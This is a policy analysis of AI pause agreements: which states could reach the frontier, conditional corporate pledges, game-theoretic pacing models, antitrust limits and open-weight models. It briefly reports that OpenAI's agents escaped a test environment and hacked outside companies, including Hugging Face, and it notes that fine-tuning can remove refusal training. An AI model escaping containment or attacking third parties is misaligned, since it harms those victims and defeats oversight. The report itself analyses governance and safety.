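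One compromise would be to rent China compute in data centres abroad instead of selling it chips. The other members could cut off access if China broke the agreement, so renting would add much less than chip sales to what China could do afterwards. But Beijing would have to accept the dependence on foreign suppliers that it has spent years trying to escape.

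## States beyond the United States and China that could reach the frontier

At least ten other states have some of what it takes to build a frontier model: France, the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Japan, India, Israel, Canada and Russia. None of them could build one today without chips that the United States or China can withhold. An agreement between those two countries could therefore keep the number of frontier states at two, as long as both refused to supply chips to anyone else and kept control of the chips already abroad.

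### What a state needs

To build a frontier model, a state needs chips, electricity, capital, researchers and a developer that will follow its instructions. It also needs all of these to be free of any other state's veto.

Many governments could afford the hardware for one training run. At $40,000 each, the 145,000 H100s needed for a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $6 billion. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), a plan for a joint laboratory outside the United States and China, allows 5 to 6 gigawatts of power for three million newer chips. At that rate, 145,000 chips would need a little over a quarter of a gigawatt.

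The full cost is much higher because a developer also needs chips for experiments. Buying as many chips as OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would cost about $70 billion at the same price. A state project might need only half that, since OpenAI uses about half its compute to serve customers.

Money alone may not be enough to recruit the researchers. Leicht budgets for about 3,000 technical staff and a senior group of 150 paid $5–8 million a year each. He wants most of them to come from existing frontier companies because they would bring those companies' unpublished methods. He warns that such hiring could soon become impossible as the companies become more secretive.

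States that rely on foreign AI models can lose access to them very quickly. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy et al., *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

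A state that trained its own model would escape that veto but not the one over chips. American rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology, so switching from Nvidia to a supplier in another country wouldn't necessarily avoid them.

A state can host a huge amount of compute and still be unable to train a model of its own. It can tax a data centre, inspect it or switch off its power, but the company that owns the chips decides who uses them and for what. The government that licensed the chips for export can also attach conditions and refuse to license more.

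*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) similarly defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer and cannot regulate a model where it is made, but has some influence over how companies deploy it.

### The ten candidates

The table groups the states by what they could do with their current money and developers. Assigning states to groups involves judgement, especially for the larger economies, which could move up a group if they spent much more.

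| State | Developer | Compute or money | Main obstacle | Could reach the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Several competing consortia | Over 260,000 Nvidia chips planned | American processors | With US consent |
| France | Mistral | Part of an EU programme worth up to about €30 billion | American chips, small developer | With US consent |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind, under an American parent | Depends on the parent | American chips and ownership | With US consent |
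| Japan | Noetra | 27,500 Nvidia chips planned | American chips, different aims | With US consent |
| UAE | Makers of the Falcon and Jais models | 5 GW campus planned with the United States | American control of chips, few researchers | With US consent |
| Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN | Sovereign wealth fund | American chips, few researchers | With US consent |
| Russia | Sber, Yandex | No known frontier-scale cluster | Western sanctions | With Chinese consent |
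| India | Several small developers | Programme of about 103 billion rupees | Budget, American chips | With others |
| Canada | Cohere | $300 million, with Germany, for safety research | Budget, American chips | With others |
| Israel | AI21 Labs and other start-ups | No known frontier-scale cluster | Size of the economy, American chips | With others |

South Korea is probably the strongest candidate. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the country plans to install more than 260,000 Nvidia chips in its national cloud infrastructure. One developer with access to all of them would have more than enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's. South Korean companies also make much of the world's high-bandwidth memory. According to South Korean science ministry figures cited by Brookings, the country produced eight notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59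 for the United States and 35 for China. None of the eight is yet as good as the best American or Chinese models.

France has an AI developer, Mistral, but too little compute to support it. Mistral's best model was 17 months behind the leader in September, and Mistral has been expanding into hosting other companies' models and selling computing capacity in Europe. Brookings notes that the company relies increasingly on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft for money and customers. The French government could direct Mistral more easily than Britain could direct Google DeepMind, but Mistral is a much weaker company.

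Britain has excellent researchers, but an American parent company controls their employer. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that Britain and Canada will not win a race to build ever larger models and should concentrate on putting AI to use.

In Japan, Noetra is developing models for robots and factories, with investment from 44 companies and organisations and plans that run to about 2030. Its 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips would match 145,000 H100s if each Rubin did the work of 5.3 H100s, which is plausible for a chip two generations newer. Japan could therefore come close to having the hardware for one large training run, even though it did not set out to build a frontier model. It would still lack the compute for experiments, and the chips would remain exposed to American export controls.

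Saudi Arabia and the UAE have money and energy but few researchers. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund backs HUMAIN, which works on data centres, models and applications. The UAE has been building its expertise for longer. It appointed an AI minister in 2017 and announced an AI university in 2019, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

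Russia is the only one of the ten states that would need China's consent to reach the frontier. The United States and its allies have barred sales of advanced chips to Russia since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, which leaves China as the main legal source. Chinese developers are short of chips themselves, so the Chinese government would have to put a Russian project ahead of its own companies.

India's programme amounts to a little over $1 billion. That would buy roughly 30,000 chips at $40,000 each, enough for a training run the size of GPT-5's but about a fifth of what Grok 4's took. India's economy could support a far larger budget, so its place in the table could change within a few years. Israel's place would be harder to change, because $70 billion is roughly a tenth of its annual output. The UAE's economy is no larger than Israel's, but it can draw on enormous sovereign wealth funds.

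Canada has mostly chosen not to try to reach the frontier. Open Canada's *Canada Can Become Critical to the World* argues that the country should have a few things that other countries would hate to lose, as the Netherlands does with ASML. One of its suggested bets is safety research at LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's laboratory, which received $300 million from the Canadian and German governments.

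### A joint middle-power project

Pooling resources would solve the budget problem. Leicht's proposed laboratory would cost about $500 billion over four years. Chips and data centres would take $275–300 billion, staff about $65 billion, and subsidies and other payments to keep voters' support about $80 billion. Most of the rest would be spent on buying existing companies, renting compute and improving power grids. Leicht says his figures could be off by a lot. He thinks no single country could raise the money.

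This cost assumes that the leading developers keep advancing, and catching up would cost much less if they stopped. Even the European Union's existing plans might then provide enough chips. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven AI "gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion that it hopes private investors will add. At Leicht's prices, €30 billion would buy and house about 350,000 chips, more than twice as many as Grok 4's training run used. But seven sites would average only 50,000 chips each, they would have other customers, and the first should open in about mid-2028.

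The bigger difficulty is that the United States could block the sale of the chips. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the project's members would threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, raw materials and perhaps memory chips that American companies need. Nvidia would then have a reason to lobby Washington on the project's behalf. Brookings advises middle powers against such threats because they would invite the confrontation those countries want to avoid. Leicht himself calls the shield a highly risky bet, and Washington seems unlikely to give way during a pause, when stopping new entrants would be one of its main aims.

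The coalition would also be hard to hold together. Leicht expects the European Union, Canada and Australia to form the core, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend so heavily on American security guarantees. Washington could also buy off individual members. Britain, for example, might well prefer large American data centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls to an uncertain share in a joint laboratory. Leicht would make members irrevocably commit most of their money and infrastructure in advance. This is a sensible remedy, but it would also make states more afraid to join.

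If the project overcame all this, he thinks it could deploy a frontier model about two years after its launch. He doesn't expect governments to try ("In the real world, none of this will happen"), and European budgets so far are consistent with that prediction.

Other proposals would leave allies more dependent on the United States. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies. The partners would first agree to buy the next generation of leading chips for a shared training cluster, and the partnership could later absorb their other frontier projects. This would give allies a share in a frontier model without creating another decision-maker who could break an agreement.

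Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes a project led by "bridge powers", meaning mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources. It says these countries must now choose between depending on American or Chinese systems and being weakened by refusing to use them. A successful project would add only one frontier actor to the current two, because its members would have to decide together. That would be much better for a restraint agreement than six national projects.

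Brookings recommends a more modest plan in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would share training runs and computing infrastructure, concentrate on industrial AI and robotics, and use government purchasing to give suppliers a market. This would still cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. The aim would be to avoid being at another country's mercy, and a pause at the frontier wouldn't stop them from achieving it.

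### American chips in the Gulf

The UAE could one day host more compute than Leicht's project could use in its first years. During President Trump's visit in 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. At Leicht's ratio of power to chips, the campus could hold about 2.7 million Blackwell-class chips when complete. A training run the size of Grok 4's would need about a twentieth of those chips.

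In normal times, the United States would have several ways to stop the UAE from using those chips as it pleased. Washington can withhold export licences for later phases of the campus, and American companies that operate the machines could lock out other users. The UAE also relies on the United States for defence and technology, and has too few experienced frontier researchers to replace the Americans quickly.

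A seizure would be harder to deal with, because the chips would keep working if the UAE's government took over the buildings. The government could lose all future supplies, but once it had a team and a method, a training run would take only about 100 days. The seized chips would also stay useful for longer during a pause than in an ordinary race.

A seizure still seems unlikely, because the UAE would be giving up its place in the American technology system for one model. It joined Pax Silica early in 2026 and signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. The greater risk may be that an Emirati company gradually rents more of the campus, trains its own researchers on it and becomes able to run a frontier project without openly breaking with Washington.

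An agreement could reduce both risks by limiting how many chips a non-signatory may host, or by requiring members' own companies to operate those chips. Members could also bring the host country into the agreement. The UAE's signature may help a pause more than that of a state with better researchers but no large data centres.

### Reasons to join, free ride or play host

Most of these states would probably give up little by joining a pause, because they do little frontier development. A pause would also make them safer and stop the leaders from pulling further ahead.

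Several of their governments have called for more control of AI, though usually for less than a slowdown. Leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September. They asked for mandatory testing before models are deployed, shared reporting of serious incidents, and an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, but not for a slowdown or a pause. Of the ten candidates, only Canada and the UAE were among the original signatories.

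Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, went further five days earlier and endorsed pacing AI in her annual address, according to The Brussels Times. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised in his UN speech that Britain would lead on a global AI agreement, although his government had not signed the joint call, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Neither leader has yet had to give anything up as a result.

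Canada wants a "global technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. On 3 December its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the need for the board had become more urgent but did not confirm that anyone would set it up (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026).

Such states could also help the United States and China trust each other. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for research proposals, suggests they could act as neutral parties in verifying agreements. Britain already tests frontier models, and it has agreed with Canada to exchange evaluation methods and information on emerging risks. However, China may not regard either country as neutral, because both are close American allies.

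The argument for free riding starts from the June cut-off. If Washington can cut off access to the best models overnight, a government may conclude that it needs its own, and a pause by the leaders would be its best chance to build one. By signing, it would give up that chance and accept permanent dependence on the two states that had frontier models when the pause began. Signatories of the September call asked for more oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits, which suggests that they would not accept any agreement that left them with nothing.

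A pause could also weaken the reason for building a national model. Winter-Levy and colleagues argue that a middle power's best strategy depends on how fast the frontier advances and how far ahead it is of cheap alternatives. They expect the harshest American restrictions when progress is fast and the gap is large. A pause would slow progress and give cheap alternatives time to improve. A government that could buy or download something nearly as good would have less reason to spend tens of billions on its own model.

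*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* advises these countries to help the United States win the AI race against China, and to use its need for their help as a bargaining chip. A government that took this advice would resist a pause, because its help would be less valuable to Washington once the race stopped.

States with land, energy and capital but no frontier developer would be the most tempted to host a company that wanted to keep training during a pause, since the pause could leave their data centres half empty. The company would still need to bring its own chips or find some that no member of the agreement could switch off. The UAE has endorsed both the September call and the San Francisco Declaration, which is some evidence that it wouldn't host such a company, though neither document would forbid it.

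Most of these states would probably join if the agreement guaranteed them access to existing models. Without that guarantee, South Korea and France would have the strongest reasons to stay out, because each has developers that could benefit if the leaders paused. The Gulf states would also need an assurance that their data centres could keep running existing models. Otherwise they would bear much of the burden of a pause, even though they did not cause the race.

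### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has offered these states another forum. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Of the ten candidates, press reports of the signing name only Russia as a founder.

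WAICO's founding agreement commits it to promoting cooperation and global governance, and to keeping AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). None of these broad aims would limit the training of frontier models. President Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That could help members use AI, but would do little to help them compete at the frontier.

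WAICO might still help an agreement, since it gives Beijing a place to persuade countries that would never attend a meeting in Washington. Most of its founding members are not developing frontier AI, but some could host data centres. If China had agreed to a pause, it could use the organisation to ask them not to take in developers trying to escape the pause.

For now, WAICO is part of a contest for partners. Reuters reported in August on a draft State Department letter, which Brookings describes in detail. The letter would tell recipients that they cannot combine membership of Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The draft does not name China, and Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send it. Brookings worries that the wording could also cover an independent project by American allies.

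Kazakhstan has joined both the American and Chinese groups. Its AI minister went to Shanghai to sign the WAICO agreement three weeks after visiting Washington to join Pax Silica, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. The country has cheap electricity and an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a "data centre valley". It is far from building a frontier model, but it might attract developers who want to keep working during a pause. If the United States forced Kazakhstan to choose and it chose WAICO, American officials would have less influence over those data centres, and a pause would depend more on China's willingness to use its influence there.

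## Companies that decline to slow down

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to rivals that carry on. To avoid this, it can make a conditional pledge to slow down if named rivals verifiably do so too. The pledge doesn't bind the company unless the rivals act, so the company can make it without trusting them. But no company will slow down if each waits for the others to go first.

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic said that, given systems to verify compliance, it expected to hold back its own development "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). This was an expectation, which is weaker than a promise, and Anthropic did not name any rivals. It also acknowledged that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but it left those rules open.

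OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters on 29 July that pacing AI as models become more capable was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He did not specify a rate or any conditions.

Anthropic's position has since become less clear. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks him to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone. The answer matters because a conditional pledge means little if the company would still object once its rivals had met the condition.

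### From the July letter to the White House Accord

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

A week later, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked Washington to back international work on the technical and regulatory tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

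The letter's signatories asked for the means to slow down later, without committing anyone to do so now. They said "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. In an earlier open letter, published in 2023, the Future of Life Institute had asked every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead notes that tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

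*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed only to the first, which doesn't limit its speed.

Altman agreed with the essay and promised to admit evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter, but not Mark Zuckerberg or Jensen Huang, the heads of Meta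 and Nvidia. Nvidia would have a commercial reason to resist a slowdown, since it sells the chips that AI companies use.

Both companies did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Gan describes its four layers: internal controls that monitor what models can do, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audits. It also sets no limit on speed, so a signatory can refuse to slow down without breaking it.

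### What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic held back

There is no good evidence that rivals slowed down in response to either company. In August, soon after OpenAI's pause, Google, xAI and Meta each released what was its highest-scoring model in Epoch's September data. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's proposals. By then Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January.

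These releases are a poor test, though, because companies begin training a model months before they release it, and Amodei announced the delay only on 30 November. A better test would be whether rivals postponed their next training runs, but outsiders usually cannot see this.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and may extend the delay if its security and safety work is not far enough along by January. Small-scale research continues in the meantime, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The delay was a real sacrifice, because at the frontier's recent rate of progress six weeks corresponds to about 1.6 points on Epoch's index, twice the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI on 1 September.

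Anthropic also benefited from the delay. It moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Its shares, which had been trading for less than a month, were up about 8% early on the day of the announcement. Investors don't seem to have feared the delay, though the rise doesn't prove they liked it.

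Anthropic's other new limit is much smaller. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Claude might reach a dangerous level of capability six generations after the start of full self-improvement, in which models design their own successors. Six waits of 14 days would total only 12 weeks, while six of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would total 12 to 18 months.

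### When two firms would hold back by themselves

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* identifies when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. In its model, each firm can choose any speed from zero (a pause) to one (full speed) and change it at any time. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than one. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

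A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β. Let λ be the effective risk of racing, meaning the constant rate of disaster that would cost a firm as much as the changing risk it actually faces. The outcome depends on where λ lies:

| Effective risk (λ) | What the two firms can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
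| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

Pacing here means advancing together at the speed of the safety threshold. When the risk is low, each firm earns more if both race than if both pace, so no promise to pace would last. A firm that slows down alone loses its own growth and is still hurt by its rival's progress, so slowing down while its rival keeps racing benefits it only if the risk is above a higher limit.

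In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1. With λ at 0.9, two firms that start level at the threshold each get a payoff of 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. If one firm has a small lead and its rival always races, the leader gets 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing again, slightly less than the 0.345 from racing throughout. Both firms would prefer that both slow down, but neither will do so if it expects the other to race.

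A conditional pledge is most useful in this middle range, because it can change what each firm expects. It could also help outsiders tell why a company refuses to slow down. A company that only fears its rivals should be willing to make the pledge if it trusts the verification, while one that thinks the risk is low would still refuse. Better evidence of danger would do more to change the second company's mind than promises from competitors.

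Faster safety progress lowers both limits and so favours pacing. But firms may keep racing if the frontier is already far above the safety threshold, because they would lose too much growth and face danger while waiting for safety to catch up.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm's progress stays hidden for a time L, the firm can race unnoticed and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. In the middle range, firms keep pacing only if L is short enough. With the example's numbers and a constant risk above the threshold, the maximum L under the paper's formula is about seven times as long when λ is 0.9 as when it is 0.6, so firms that fear disaster less need to see each other's work much sooner.

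The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised could shorten this delay. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assess its models and safety practices. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, which rivals could not have learned from a product launch. However, thezvi thinks the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised because they want to protect trade secrets.

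Anthropic's recent pause in releasing new frontier models to the public could have the opposite effect, because rivals see less of the company's research if it continues internally. Musk's suggestion that companies withhold new capabilities while continuing research has the same weakness. Withholding capabilities may not remove the danger either. In this version of the model, hidden capabilities are harmless until release, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

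### What one laboratory's restraint achieves

Gan's model of three racing laboratories leaves less room for voluntary restraint. As before, each laboratory starts by spending 50% of its compute on capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. The table compares what happens if one laboratory cuts that share with what happens if a rule holds all three to the same share.

| Research share of the restrained laboratory | Rivals' response | Risk if one holds back | Risk if all three do | Part of the common rule's benefit that one achieves |
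|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

A laboratory that almost stops on its own achieves only about a quarter of what the common rule would. Its rivals do slow down somewhat, but their response depends on what they are competing for. After a small cut by one of three laboratories, the others slow down if the prize for commercial leadership is worth more than three times the business each laboratory keeps whether or not it leads, and speed up if the prize is worth less than that. With four laboratories, the prize would have to be worth more than eight times that business for the others to slow down.

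Gan argues that a voluntary pledge by all three would fail too, because each could gain by speeding up again. The laboratories in his model choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't retaliate if one cheats. The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can retaliate, so pacing sometimes lasts. Real companies can also respond to each other, but only to behavior they can observe, so the case for conditional pledges depends heavily on evaluators or other monitoring.

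The Accord fares poorly in Gan's model because it doesn't reduce what each laboratory gains from speed. If its audits led all three to raise safety research from 5% of their compute to 25%, they would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the compute from their customers. The risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, a slightly larger reduction than one laboratory achieves by almost stopping. But the Accord doesn't require any particular level of safety research. With a common rule on speed, raising safety research to 25% would reduce the risk to about 4%.

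### The antitrust obstacle

American competition law may forbid the companies from agreeing to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint promise not to develop or release new models could look like an agreement to limit output.

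Felstead uses a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the danger varies with the design of a pause. Under this scheme, evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, which pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with those capabilities and met agreed safety thresholds.

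Companies that each decide for themselves whether to pause face little legal risk, because they have made no agreement. A formal contract to pause carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses, are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. Verification and penalties make a pause more likely to last, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Conditional pledges could carry the same risk if companies negotiated them together.

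One argument for treating frontier AI as a special case under antitrust law is that most of the possible victims of a catastrophe are not customers of these companies. A court might accept that, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument from engineers who had banned competitive bidding. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, could also issue guidance on safety agreements. Even then, state attorneys general could still sue, and a company that lost a private case could owe three times the damages.

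Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at defined capability thresholds, since companies that obey the law are not conspiring. He sees no sign that Congress will pass one soon.

### What a national law would change

A law that limited the speed of AI development would end most free riding among American companies. Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would let the authorities halt the training or release of a model whose safeguards were too weak for its capabilities. It would limit speed most directly by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend that wait.

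Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that such a law would let established companies write the rules and would depend entirely on the regulator's judgement. His first worry is reasonable, but a waiting period would slow the established companies too. The second is harder to answer, because a regulator with the power to stop training could use it badly or fail to use it.

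Foreign developers could still free ride. If the waiting period delayed three generations of American models in full, the total delay would be six to nine months, about as long as China's present lag. Chinese developers that kept up their pace could then catch up, though they would probably take longer because they would have fewer new American models to learn from. American companies could also do other work during each wait, so the real delay would be shorter. An American developer would struggle to escape the law by moving abroad, since most of its chips would stay under American control.

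A national law would also not meet Anthropic's description of a meaningful pause, which requires well-resourced laboratories "in multiple countries" to stop under the same conditions. The chip controls Amodei wants to keep might protect the American lead for a few generations of models, but they give China a reason not to join a pause.

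## Open-weight developers and new entrants during a pause

An open-weight developer publishes the weights of its models for anyone to download. During a pause, such releases could keep outsiders close to the frontier even if they have never trained a large model. How much an outsider gains depends on whether it wants to use the model, adapt it or build a stronger one.

### What an outsider can do with a published model

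Using a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). At one byte each, the weights would fit in the memory of about 40 H100s, while repeating xAI's Grok 4 training run would take about 145,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within about a year.

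Adapting a model means training it further on new examples, such as medical records or a company's own software. Xinhua reports that by March 2026 users had made more variants of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined. Further training can also undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

To build a stronger model, an outsider also needs training data, methods and researchers, and the weights reveal little about any of these. "Open source" in AI mostly means open weights, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). But with Kimi K3, Moonshot also released a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure.

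A group becomes a frontier actor only by building a frontier model. A criminal group running a published model has no means of building a more capable one, though it may do a lot of damage with the one it has. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, for instance, produced working attacks, at a cost of about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped.

The line between adapting a model and building one is blurred, though. DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024 and trained it further to make R1. In Epoch AI's data, V3 scores 133.1 and the May 2025 version of R1 scores 142.2, a gain equal to about eight months of progress at the frontier's current pace. Epoch estimates that the further training raised the total number of calculations only from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 4.0 × 10²⁴. About 200 H100s could do the extra work in 100 days. An outsider starting from V3's weights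 would have needed more, because it would first have had to discover DeepSeek's method. But a cap that counted only the calculations in each new run would miss work on this scale, so an agreement would have to count those used to train the original model as well.

A developer can't recall model weights once it has published them, because others can copy them, pass them on and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. Anthropic, by contrast, could suspend its models after Washington's June order because they ran on machines it controlled. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer that publishes weights also permanently loses the ability to ban users or repair safeguards. A restraint agreement could therefore stop future releases, but every model published before it began would stay in circulation.

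### How far behind open-weight models are

Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and Xiaomi. Elsewhere, Mistral and Nvidia both released open models in November, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but its stronger Muse Spark is available only through Meta's service. Closed developers also release the weights of weaker models. In August 2025 OpenAI released one that scored nine points below GPT-5, which came out the same week.

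Open-weight models have many more developers than closed models, which have only four substantial providers according to Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter on open models. The number of open-weight developers is still growing. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three big Chinese companies from other parts of the technology industry have started developing their own models.

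Epoch AI has measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in general ability, and both Epoch and UK AISI have measured the gap in hacking.

| Measurement | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
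| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch calculated its 2026 figure with the same day-by-day method it used for China's lag, but with a different criterion for when two models were level. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. This criterion is generous, and the lag rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score outright.

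The true general gap is probably even larger. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones, and that closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also notes that the outside companies that host Chinese models for private tests sometimes run them badly, which would make the gap look too large.

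Giving models tools can almost close the gap between them on some tests. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* (2026) reports that on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 36.8 without tools and Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3. With web search and code execution, they scored 63.9 and 63.6. An outsider may therefore be closer to the frontier in what its models can do in practice than tests without tools suggest.

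AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on the 32-step network attack, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The network had no active defenders, so neither result shows that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-guarded company.

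These lags describe past progress. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen, and AISI doesn't claim that open-weight models will match them as quickly as they matched earlier advances. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

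### If the closed developers stopped today

Suppose that every closed developer stops training stronger models in December 2026 and no open-weight developer signs the agreement. In practice, governments would decide whether most developers pause, so the closest realistic case is an American pause that exempts open models, or one that China and France refuse to join.

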